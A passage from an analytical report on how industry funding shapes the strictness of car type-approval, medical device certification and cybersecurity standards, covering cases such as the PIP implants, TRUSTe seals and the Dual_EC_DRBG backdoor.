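In January 2016, the European Commission proposed changing how carmakers pay for tests. Its proposed regulation, *approval and market surveillance of motor vehicles and their trailers* (2016), called for technical services to be independent of manufacturers, "including by avoiding direct or indirect payments". Each member state would instead set up a system of fees to cover the tests, the paperwork and checks on cars already sold. Carmakers would still have paid in the end, but technical services would no longer have billed them.

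The German think tank cep objected in *Type-approval and market surveillance of motor vehicles* that government-set fees would obstruct competition between testing centres. This is a fair objection if the centres compete on price and speed, but if they compete on leniency, obstructing that competition is a reason to support the proposal.

The proposal would also have left countries with an incentive to attract applications, because a carmaker could still have chosen among 28 countries, and a country that received more applications would have collected more fees. In a briefing for the inquiry, Transport & Environment (2016) blamed "regulatory capture" of the approval bodies by the industry and went further than the proposal by calling for an independent EU regulator that would test cars on the road.

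Parliament's inquiry report of March 2017 approved of the fee system as a remedy for potential conflicts of interest. By December, Parliament and the member states had agreed to drop it. ICCT's *Changes to the motor vehicle type-approval system in the European Union* (2018) explains that carmakers would continue to pay technical services directly. The EU institutions also decided against a single European approval authority.

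The final law, Regulation 2018/858, relies on more supervision instead. Since September 2020, technical services have been designated only for a limited time and must pass an on-site assessment to renew their designation. The Commission can test cars itself and start recalls, and it can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car if no member state has already imposed a penalty. Authorities and technical services also gained access to the cars' software.

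Member states must now test cars that are already on the market, but the minimum is low, at one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations, and only a fifth of those tests need to cover emissions. The auditors calculated that the Netherlands, with about 455,000 registrations in 2016, would have to test 11 vehicles a year, three of them for emissions. The Joint Research Centre planned to test another 40 to 50 models a year for the whole EU, which would slightly exceed the EPA's annual average of 40 between 2009 and 2013.

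A separate amendment in 2018 improved the checks on whether cars stay within the limits during use. Manufacturers had been solely responsible for these checks, and according to the ICCT, a type of car had a better than 75% chance of passing even if half the cars of that type were likely to fail. The amendment made it easier for a type to fail and required approval authorities to do some of the testing themselves. Outside groups can also commission tests from accredited laboratories if they can afford it, but the portable equipment alone costs around €80,000.

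The auditors' 2019 review came too early to tell whether any of this worked, and they expected nobody could judge the compulsory checks by approval authorities before 2021. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed further changes to the regulation, this time to simplify technical requirements and testing procedures. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanied that proposal.

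In the United States, it matters much less who witnesses the first test. Manufacturers can run their own approval tests without a technical service present, and the authorities repeat 15% of them, choosing some at random and others by risk. The EPA also borrows cars from private owners to check whether their emissions are still low after years of driving. German environmental groups have proposed a similar system for Europe, in which carmakers would declare their own results and an authority with no role in approvals would test cars on the road. A carmaker would then gain little from a lenient technical service, because the authority would check the results later.

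### Euro 7 and rival studies

For the EU's next emissions standard, Euro 7, the European Commission funded CLOVE, a consortium of research institutes and engineering firms, which recommended much lower NOx limits than those of Euro 6. The European carmakers' association, ACEA, commissioned studies that emphasised the cost of stricter rules. The final law, Regulation 2024/1257, left the NOx limits for cars at the Euro 6 level of 80 mg/km for diesel and 60 mg/km for petrol.

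The two sets of studies mostly answered different questions, so both could be right. CLOVE looked at how clean a car could be with good technology, while ACEA's consultants looked at what the rules would cost and whether the benefits were worth it. Whoever pays for a study chooses its question, and that choice can influence a decision even if every figure in the study is accurate. To show that funding also biased the answers, a researcher would have to compare the two sides' estimates of the same thing, such as the cost of an exhaust system that meets a given limit.

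### Industry money or national industry?

The October 2015 vote suggests that governments did more to loosen the conformity factor than the funding of experts did. Industry had dominated the working group, yet the Commission proposed 1.6. Taxpayer-funded representatives of national governments then raised it to 2.1. In a paper published that December, the ICCT also attributed the relaxation to the member states' committee, which acted after a drafting process that included both carmakers and environmental groups.

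The size of each country's car industry explains its position fairly well. Italy, Spain, the Czech Republic and Romania all make a lot of cars, and all wanted a factor well above the Commission's. Denmark and Ireland make hardly any. Denmark wanted a stricter factor, and Ireland supported the Commission's proposal. Portugal and Bulgaria are exceptions. Portugal supported the Commission even though it has a large Volkswagen plant, and Bulgaria asked for the most lenient factor even though it makes few cars.

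Governments may also have had reasons of their own. Romania argued that the strict and lenient options would prevent nearly the same amount of pollution, and several governments complained that they had too little time to study the text. The vote also doesn't rule out that industry money had an influence, since a ministry without its own test laboratory may get its figures from carmakers. The minutes don't show where each government's preferred factor came from.

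There is a stronger case that industry participation caused delay. The original plan was for the road test to apply to new models from 2014, but they didn't have to meet the final factor until 2020. The October vote added little to this delay, because the Commission had already proposed September 2019 for the final step. Much of the delay dates from 2012, when the Commission decided that carmakers needed three more years to redesign their diesels. Paid industry experts probably slowed the working group by some months after that, but nobody has measured how many.

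A dispute about Fiat Chrysler offers a rough comparison of verdicts by two approval authorities. The German authority claimed that some of the company's vehicles switched off their exhaust treatment after 22 minutes, just longer than the official test. The Italian authority had approved those vehicles and refused to act. Approval authorities in the EU usually get part of their income from carmakers' fees, so funding alone doesn't explain why the two disagreed. The Italian authority was judging a company with long-standing ties to Italy, and acting would have meant admitting that its own approval was a mistake. Germany itself imposed no penalty on Volkswagen under the type-approval rules, and the European Commission opened proceedings against Germany for that.

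Having carmakers pay for their own assessments can still do harm. A technical service that feared losing customers had good reason not to test a car on the road, and studies of competing vehicle inspection stations test the effect of this fear more directly. But a state fee system would have left 28 governments in charge of approvals, and many of them had carmakers to protect.

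## How did fees from manufacturers affect the approval of medical devices?

Medical device manufacturers pay for their own approval in both the European Union and the United States, but only European manufacturers can choose who decides. For all but the simplest devices, they hire one of dozens of notified bodies. A notified body has more power than the technical services that test cars, because it issues the certificate itself. The device can then carry the CE mark, which allows its sale throughout the EU. An American manufacturer pays a fee to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency, and can't take its application to a competitor, but the industry negotiates with the FDA over how quickly the agency must work.

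### A fictitious hip

In 2012, reporters from the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tried to get a European certificate for a hip implant that didn't exist. They based it on a metal-on-metal hip that its maker had recalled worldwide, and their dossier stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), they presented the dossier to 14 notified bodies in five countries.

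Some of the notified bodies competed for the reporters' business on price, speed and success rates. An official at ITC, a Czech notified body, told the reporters it was on the side of manufacturers rather than patients. An employee of a Turkish body said notified bodies lowered their standards to attract more work, and a Hungarian body said its clients rarely, if ever, failed. Only a few bodies would have insisted on a clinical study. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a company in Seoul that called itself ITC's exclusive partner and offered what amounted to guaranteed access to the European market.

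A summary by Newcastle University, *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, adds that bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved the hip, and that one of them charged a different fee depending on whether the application passed. Such a fee gives a body a more direct reason to be lenient than the hope of repeat business does.

None of the bodies issued a final certificate, though, and sales staff may promise things that the engineers would later refuse. SGS, one of the companies named in the investigation, said its technical review would have caught the problem, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. The Hungarian health authority also investigated and concluded that the country's notified bodies knew about the risks and made no offer because they had too little data about the device, according to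 the Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*.

The investigation therefore shows that some assessors were willing to give lax verdicts, but not how often they did. A lax threshold was also part of the problem. A British parliamentary committee criticised European approvals for relying too much on an implant's similarity to an existing one instead of a clinical investigation (UK Parliament, *Tighten safety on medical implants*, 2012). A notified body that didn't ask for a clinical study may just have been following the rules.

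Manufacturers can choose among many notified bodies, so they need only one lenient assessor to get a device approved. The committee said that manufacturers were looking for the least strict regime, and wanted a public record of every approach to a notified body so that outsiders could see when manufacturers did this.

Quoted prices for a certificate also varied widely, from €2,750 to €50,000. If an assessor charged €100 an hour, the lowest quote would pay for less than 28 hours of work. The quotes may not have covered the same work, but even an unbiased assessor could miss a fault in so little time.

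Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, responded by making its voluntary code of conduct mandatory for members, as it announced in *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article*. The code covers how members organise themselves, manage staff competence and carry out assessments, but manufacturers still chose and paid the notified bodies that assessed their devices.

### The missing gel

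The best-documented failure of a notified body involves Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in 2004. The design specified a medical gel made by NuSil, but from October 2002 PIP filled implants with a cheap gel of its own. It sold almost a million implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*.

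French courts convicted PIP's managers of fraud. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland points out that the criminal courts counted it among the victims, and argues that its job was to check PIP's procedures rather than test the implants.

But an auditor could have detected the fraud from PIP's records. In 2004, PIP bought no NuSil gel but made about 20,000 of the implants, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. PIP deleted its purchases of unauthorised gel from its purchasing database but did not falsify the NuSil figures. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department that November and at later audits. If they had compared the amount of NuSil gel bought with the number of implants made, they would have seen that the implants had to contain something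 else.

PIP's employees hid the unauthorised gel only when they heard that an audit was coming. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced every one, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). An announced audit has the same weakness as the published driving cycle for cars, because a manufacturer can prepare for it.

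European law allowed unannounced visits but did not require them. The EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make such visits, examine devices or read business records, but that they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. Courts then spent years deciding whether TÜV Rheinland had failed in that duty:

| Court | Date | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | July 2015 | TÜV Rheinland was not at fault |
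| EU Court of Justice | February 2017 | Notified bodies have a duty to be alert, but no general duty to visit unannounced |
| Cour de cassation | October 2018 | Overturned the 2015 ruling |
| German Federal Court | February 2020 | A notified body's liability to patients does not arise from its contract, but can arise outside it |
| Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | February 2021 | TÜV Rheinland was liable |
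| Cour de cassation | May 2023 | Upheld the finding of negligence but sent the damages back to a lower court |

In 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional payment of €3,000 each, or about €40 million in total before any final damages (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The Cour de cassation objected that the appeal court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants from April 2001 onwards, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could have noticed the missing gel only in November 2004.

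The PIP case shows fraud by the manufacturer, a weak inspection procedure and a negligent assessor, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of fees. The French courts found that TÜV Rheinland was careless, not that it ignored the gel to keep a client. A French public agency discovered the fraud in March 2010, after the implants had ruptured unusually often and PIP had been using the gel for more than seven years. In May 2000, American authorities had refused to let PIP's implants onto the market, but this was two years before the fraud began, so the refusal is weak evidence about whether they would have caught it.

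Liability gives a notified body a reason to be strict that its fees don't, because a body that expects to compensate thousands of patients for a careless audit has more to lose than one client's business. This incentive is probably weak if courts take as long as they did with PIP, where the first appeal ruling against the assessor came eleven years after the fraud was discovered.

### Recalls in Europe and the United States

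*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) gives broader evidence about Europe's system than individual scandals can. It followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. Of the devices approved first in the EU, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. After statistical adjustment, the rate was nearly three times as high for the EU-first devices.

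The most likely explanation is that Europe had a laxer threshold. At the time, Europe required makers of high-risk devices to show that the devices were safe and performed as intended. For the highest-risk devices, the FDA also required evidence that they were effective in patients. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) found that only seven of 27 heart devices newly approved in Europe also had FDA approval, which came three to seven years after European approval. Recall rates could therefore differ even if every notified body applied European law perfectly.

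The order of approval may also matter, because if a device reaches European patients first and causes harm, the FDA can learn from the experience before making its own decision. Europe was not always faster, however, since the FDA approved orthopaedic devices more quickly (OrthoBuzz, 2016).

To isolate the effect of fees, researchers would have to compare devices regulated under the same law. They could check, for instance, whether notified bodies that compete hardest for clients approve more devices that manufacturers later recall. For a long time, however, outsiders often couldn't find out which body had approved a device. The systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes an attempt to get this information and the clinical data from the manufacturers of 192 devices that had been recalled or withdrawn in Britain. Only four manufacturers supplied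 both. The review found only one report that directly compared European and American recalls, and AdvaMed, an American device industry association, had paid for it.

Doctors may have partly corrected for the lower threshold. A researcher who co-wrote the Hwang study told TCTMD, in *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, that European clinicians seemed to be waiting for American trial results before recommending new devices. Lerner and Tirole's model predicts such distrust when users know that a certifier is friendly to sponsors.

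### Fees in return for speed

Congress introduced fees for FDA device reviews in 2002, ten years after it did so for drugs. In recent years, these fees have paid for between a third and a half of the agency's device programme, compared with about two-thirds of its programme for human drugs. Unlike the Environmental Protection Agency, the FDA keeps the fees it collects.

A manufacturer pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its device, so reviewers don't lose a customer by rejecting one. The industry exerts its influence earlier, when it renegotiates the fees with the FDA every five years. Their agreements include performance goals meant to ensure that the FDA uses the money to review products faster and more transparently, according to Mondaq's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization*.

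For most lower- and medium-risk devices, the FDA's goal is to decide 95% of applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. A rejection counts as a decision, so the agency can meet its goals without approving anything. But a rejection needs good reasons, and a reviewer who has doubts near the deadline may not have had time to find them.

The best evidence that deadlines matter comes from drugs, which are reviewed under similar agreements. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of getting a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

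Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the first figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to almost 28. FDA staff also disputed the data. In 2012, Carpenter and different colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suggested that deadlines cut short the final stage of discussion.

These results point to lax decisions, but the cause would be rushed reviews rather than a wish to please the manufacturers who paid. The same thing could happen if Congress funded the FDA entirely from taxes but kept the deadlines. Without the industry's money, though, the FDA would have fewer reviewers. In the current agreement, manufacturers accepted higher fees in exchange for more than 500 new staff at the FDA's device centre, according to MedTech Dive. Extra staff can make reviews more thorough as well as faster, whereas a tighter deadline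 alone only speeds them up.

Fees also cannot explain the most criticised American threshold. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires only "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. Congress created this route in 1976, long before device makers paid the FDA any fees. *From Registry to Reality* reports that the Institute of Medicine wanted to abolish the route because it could not assure safety and effectiveness.

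The United States also has a limited version of the European arrangement. Since the late 1990s, makers of some lower-risk devices have been able to hire an accredited private reviewer to assess their application and send the FDA a recommendation. The FDA makes the decision, and for years its staff routinely repeated much of the private reviewers' work. This removed most of the time saved, but it also meant that manufacturers gained little by finding a lenient reviewer. In the fee agreement that took effect in 2017, the FDA promised to improve the programme so that it could stop repeating the reviews. A simple comparison of recalls after private and FDA reviews wouldn't show which reviewer is stricter, because manufacturers choose which devices to send to private reviewers.

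### Who pays for device standards, and who can reject them

Both systems rely on standards that industry largely pays to write. Under the European law that applied to PIP, a notified body had to presume a quality system was adequate if it followed the relevant harmonised standards. In the United States, manufacturers often show that a device meets FDA requirements by following standards from ISO or the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). AAMI also organises American participation in many of ISO's device committees.

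As in other standards work, employers pay for the time their experts spend on device standards committees. These employers include manufacturers, test laboratories, hospitals and the FDA. FDA staff give the committees some technical knowledge that no manufacturer has paid for directly, although user fees help pay those staff.

After a committee finishes a standard, American law allows the FDA to recognise all or only part of it. A manufacturer can then declare that its device follows the recognised part instead of submitting some of the detailed test data. If the FDA considers a clause too weak, it can decline to recognise that clause and ask for other evidence.

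ISO 10993-1 is the basic standard for judging whether the materials in a device could harm the body. It lists the biological effects a manufacturer should consider, depending on which tissue the device touches and for how long. The FDA has recognised only part of the standard, and its guidance adds effects to the list. A manufacturer that follows only the ISO list may therefore have more work to do before it can sell the device in the United States.

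Partial recognition lets the FDA, a public agency, reject individual clauses of a standard that industry helped to pay for. This should also influence the drafting, since manufacturers gain less from a lenient clause if the FDA is likely to reject it. But it protects only the American market, and it depends on the FDA having enough experts to notice a weak clause.

### Stricter rules and a shortage of assessors

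The PIP case heavily influenced the EU's new device rules, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). Regulation 2017/745 still lets manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, but experts from the Commission and other member states now help assess a notified body before its own country designates it. A notified body can't tie its managers' or assessors' pay to the results of assessments, and a lead auditor should normally stop auditing the same manufacturer after three years.

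It has also become harder for manufacturers to shop around among notified bodies. A manufacturer can't apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose whether it withdrew an earlier application to another body before that body made a decision. For some of the riskiest implants, a panel of outside experts reviews the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years. When the European Commission first recommended such visits in 2013, it noted that no established practice existed for them. The new minimum is a clear improvement on the eight announced visits to PIP, but the British committee had wanted an unannounced audit at least once a year.

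Stricter requirements for evidence and for notified bodies also created a queue. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* explains that the EU repeatedly extended the deadlines for moving devices to the new rules because notified bodies lacked capacity. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) mentions uncertainty for companies and delays in patients' access to devices. The shortage probably made notified bodies more independent, because a body with a long waiting list has less reason to fear losing a client. But patients may suffer if a useful device arrives late or its maker withdraws it. Small manufacturers find the costs hardest to bear.

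In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision that would set deadlines for completing conformity assessments, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). It would also cut notified bodies' fees by 50% for micro-enterprises and 25% for small ones, according to Casus Consulting's *MDR IVDR Reform Proposal COM(2025)1023* (2026). Separate draft rules cover timelines, quotations and cost transparency, according to Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules*. Parliament and the Council must agree on the main proposal before it becomes law.

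These changes could bring back some of the old pressure on assessors. Suppose an assessment costs a notified body €30,000 and it normally charges €40,000. If it could charge a micro-enterprise only €20,000, it would have to do less work, accept a loss or earn more from large clients, which would make it more dependent on them. Clearer quotations would help manufacturers compare prices, but could also encourage them to choose the cheapest assessment. A European deadline could cause the same haste as an American one, and the assessor would also risk losing a client. The effects would extend to AI-enabled devices, whose notified bodies must also meet requirements in the AI Act, according to Gleiss Lutz.

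The US FDA and the medical device industry agreed in principle by March 2026 on fees for 2028 to 2032. The talks began in October 2025, and such talks normally take about 18 months, according to RAPS's *FDA reaches agreement in principle with industry for MDUFA VI negotiations*. The fees would total about $580 million a year, roughly 1.5% more than the baseline, and the deadlines for decisions would stay the same, MedTech Dive reports.

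Patients' representatives had less influence on the deal than industry did. The FDA met with outside stakeholders separately from its negotiations with industry, according to the dates in Law360's *FDA User Fee Talks Offer Clues on Upcoming Reforms* (2026). At a public meeting in August 2026, industry leaders broadly supported the agreement, while patient groups wanted more emphasis on the safety of devices already on sale (Reuter, *Device firms back latest MDUFA deal, while patients want more postmarket safety*, 2026). Congress has to approve the fees, and it could still add goals for finding dangerous devices to the goals for quick decisions.

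## What has funding done to the strictness of cybersecurity standards and certificates?

A security product has to resist deliberate attacks, so a test is of little use unless the tester tries as hard to break the product as a criminal would. But the product's maker usually pays the tester, and benefits if the tester finds nothing. Buyers can rarely judge security for themselves, and the losses from a breach often fall on somebody else. Governments have also paid for security standards, including one of the most trusted in the world and another that an intelligence agency appears to have sabotaged.

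### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and payment terminals. Its requirements vary between products. A document called a protection profile sets requirements for a type of product, and the vendor writes a security target, which states what its product should withstand and which parts the evaluation covers. The vendor chooses and pays a licensed laboratory to check those claims. A government body reads the laboratory's report and decides whether to issue a certificate, which other countries in the scheme recognise.

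The US government used to evaluate products itself. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for protecting classified information, did this under earlier criteria known as the Orange Book. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) accept that there were good economic reasons to hand the work to commercial laboratories, but argue that a vendor will want a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner.

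The threat of losing its licence is supposed to keep a laboratory strict. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost one, while laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009), in *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices*, suggest that government agencies feared revoking licences would undermine confidence in the system, and may not have wanted to drive evaluation work abroad. National car authorities had a similar reason to be lenient with their own industry.

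Vendors can influence the requirements as well as the evaluation result, because anyone can propose a protection profile (a set of security requirements for a type of product) and get a laboratory to evaluate it. Drimer and colleagues describe a profile for cash machines whose writers chose not to include a security policy. The profile, written in 1999, missed many problems that experts already knew about.

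Even a strict evaluation can mislead if its scope is narrow. Banks used a device called the IBM 4758 to protect cryptographic keys. It was certified at the highest level of FIPS 140, an American standard that also lets vendors choose and pay their laboratories. The evaluators thoroughly examined the hardware and core software, but not the IBM program that controlled what bank staff could do with the keys. Researchers later extracted keys through that program without defeating the hardware. The laboratory may still have been right about everything it examined. Murdoch and colleagues say that vendors should ideally certify the parts that most need checking, but that economic pressures lead them to certify whatever is most expedient.

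### Payment terminals that should have cost $25,000 to defeat

The terminals where shoppers type their PINs had a much clearer threshold. Under Visa's rules, a terminal could pass if defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000, or if planting a device to steal PINs would take more than ten hours. Drimer and colleagues bought two of the most widely used British models online for less than $20 each. Both had passed Visa's evaluation, but neither met any of its alternative requirements. With some practice, the researchers could collect card details and PINs in minutes, using cheap everyday materials.

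One of the terminals had also passed a Common Criteria evaluation, which required it to detect or resist such tampering. APACS, the trade association of Britain's banks, had organised the evaluation without involving any government certification body, and refused to name the laboratory or release the report. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that oversaw Common Criteria in Britain, said it would object if someone falsely called a product "certified", but not if they called it "evaluated". The failure is therefore little evidence of how well government bodies check official certificates, but it does show how easily a bank or vendor could benefit from the scheme's reputation while avoiding government certification, its main safeguard.

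Bank customers relied on the evaluation but had no say in it. Banks approved the terminals and shops bought them, but when customers reported fraud, banks often refused refunds, arguing that the customers must have been careless with their PINs. Banks also cited certification as evidence in these disputes, but often withheld the evaluation reports. A lenient evaluation could therefore save the industry money at its customers' expense.

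APACS said that the attack was harder than the researchers described and uneconomical for criminals, and that very few terminals in Britain had been compromised. Drimer and colleagues cite a court case in which a defendant was convicted of £2 million of fraud involving tampered terminals.

It is harder to say how much of the failure was due to vendors paying the laboratories. Drimer and colleagues doubt that anyone could have built a small, cheap terminal that met the requirements. If they are right, a strict laboratory would have had to fail every product on the market. A laboratory that depended on vendors had a financial reason to be lenient, but a government laboratory might also have hesitated to block a national payment system.

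### Seals for untrustworthy websites

The statistical evidence is better for privacy seals, which websites display to reassure visitors. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer in the 2000s, charged websites up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether sites with TRUSTe's seal deserved more trust than other sites.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each registration form to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to check for spyware. Edelman combined these results with TRUSTe's January 2006 membership list and a list of about half a million popular websites. He also examined BBBOnLine, a competing seal that cost up to $7,000 a year.

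| Group of popular websites | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew these rates would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

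Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection, which happens when an offer attracts the people it should keep out. Suppose an honest shop and a site that secretly sells its visitors' addresses can both buy a seal for $5,000. The honest shop may already have a good reputation, so the seal brings it few new customers. The dishonest site may gain far more, because visitors would otherwise be suspicious. If the issuer barely checks applicants, the dishonest site has more reason to apply and is no more likely to be rejected.

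TRUSTe had little short-term reason to check more carefully. Edelman notes in the blog post *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that tough rules are unlikely when an issuer earns money from each certificate and nothing from a rejection. TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a site to change anything.

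BBBOnLine complicates the argument about fees, because its members paid too. It examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did and required them to join a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, an American business association. Three of its 287 members were untrustworthy, compared with about seven if they had been no better than other sites. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign that BBBOnLine attracted bad sites as TRUSTe did. Payment by the holder therefore seems dangerous mainly when the checks are weak. Careful checks may also be hard to sustain in a competitive market. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and had issued only 631 privacy seals when it closed the programme to new applicants.

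Edelman's study has some weaknesses. SiteAdvisor tested for spyware and junk mail, while TRUSTe's rules were mostly about privacy policies and didn't restrict downloads. Some of the 50 sites may therefore have complied with TRUSTe's rules, which would mean that the rules were lax but TRUSTe applied them correctly. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe disputed the study and argued that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, but acknowledged that its own programme would err towards calling them trustworthy.

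Complicated websites might be more likely both to buy a seal and to fail an automated test, so Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with downloads or email forms. TRUSTe's members still did worse. His suspicion of weak checks gained further support in 2014, when TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of its members between 2006 and 2013.

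### Dues and votes at ETSI

Companies can also gain influence over the text of a standard by paying for membership. ETSI's contribution classes tie both dues and votes to turnover, so a company can't buy extra votes, but the largest companies pay the most and have the most votes.

A proposal put to a vote at ETSI normally needs 71% of the weighted votes, so members with just over 29% can block it. As an invented example, suppose the largest companies have 40 votes each and the smallest have one. Three large companies, with 120 votes between them, could then defeat a proposal supported by 293 small companies. They would rarely need to use those votes, since ETSI's committees usually work by consensus. Drafters who know that the three companies can block a strict clause may soften it before any vote.

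In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the Commission objected that some multinationals had acquired more votes than the bodies representing stakeholders as a whole. Later that year, the EU adopted Regulation 2022/2480. Under it, only national standards bodies can accept or refuse a Commission request for a standard, approve the new work items the request requires, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard.

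The change probably had little direct effect on how strict harmonised standards are. National bodies already voted on ETSI's European Standards, the type of document that normally becomes a harmonised standard, and companies can still take part in drafting. National bodies also depend on experts whose employers pay for their time. The EU also had a geopolitical motive, which was to limit the influence of non-European companies on standards in areas such as cybersecurity. So although the reform reduced the formal power that comes with high dues, it isn't evidence that this power had made any particular standard more lenient.

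### Two American standards paid for by taxpayers

Two standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) show how different the results of public funding can be. In 1997, NIST invited cryptographers from around the world to propose a new cipher, a method for encrypting data, with no royalties for the winners. NIST accepted 15 candidates, including ciphers from IBM and Deutsche Telekom, and published them so that outsiders could look for weaknesses. Cryptographers found weaknesses in Deutsche Telekom's cipher at the conference where its designers presented it.

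NIST reduced the list to five in 1999 and in 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001 and now protects much of the world's data. In 2011, the best published attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key was only about four times faster than trying every key.

NIST paid for the competition, but the teams and their employers paid for the designs and much of the testing. A team that broke a rival's cipher improved its own chances of winning, so private interests made the testing stricter. A laboratory hired by a vendor, by contrast, has an incentive not to find flaws in the vendor's product.

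Dual_EC_DRBG is a method of generating random numbers, which cryptography needs for secret keys. NIST approved it in 2006 along with three other generators. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. At each step, it multiplies both points by a secret number s, then uses sQ to produce its output and sP to produce the next secret number.

An eavesdropper who sees the output normally has no practical way to get from sQ to sP. But whoever chose the points could have started with Q and a secret number e, and set P = eQ. That person could multiply sQ by e to get sP, because e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP. They would then know the next secret number and could predict all later output. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, so they would have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is easy for a computer.

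The points came from the NSA. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible back door in 2007, but NIST kept the generator. In 2013, the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST then advised against using the generator, and in 2014 removed it from its recommendations. Nobody has published the secret number, so the public evidence for a back door is strong but circumstantial.

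The standard explained how to generate new points safely, but a product that used the generator needed the listed points to qualify for FIPS 140 certification. Even an honest laboratory that applied the rules strictly would therefore have passed a product with the back door and rejected one with safer points.

The NSA also appears to have used money to encourage adoption of the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied that it had ever intended to weaken its products.

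| | AES | Dual_EC_DRBG |
|---|---|---|
| Main public funder | US government | US government |
| Source of the design | Open international competition | NSA |
| Choice of constants | Designers explained it publicly | NSA did not explain it publicly |
| Reward for finding flaws | Rival teams improved their chances of winning | No competing team stood to gain |
| NIST's response to flaws | Eliminated weak candidates | Kept the generator for years after the warning |

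Taxpayers paid for NIST and the NSA in both cases, so the source of the money can't explain why the two standards turned out so differently. The main difference is the NSA's control over the design. It tested how well the AES finalists ran on hardware but had no say in how they were designed, whereas it supplied the design for Dual_EC_DRBG while also having an interest in reading other people's communications.

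NIST also depended on the NSA for expertise. An outside panel that reviewed NIST's cryptographic work in 2014 advised it to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it if necessary. An agency that takes no money from industry can still depend on another organisation for knowledge, as the committees that set workplace chemical limits depended on manufacturers.

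### Paying experts to write the Cyber Resilience Act standards

The European Union is now funding the drafting of cybersecurity standards. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from password managers to connected toys, and most of its obligations apply from 11 December 2027. The Commission requested standards for it in February 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *New Website Launched to Support Cybersecurity Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), an EU agency and the European Free Trade Association fund two projects, STAN4CR and STAN4CR2, to speed up the work.

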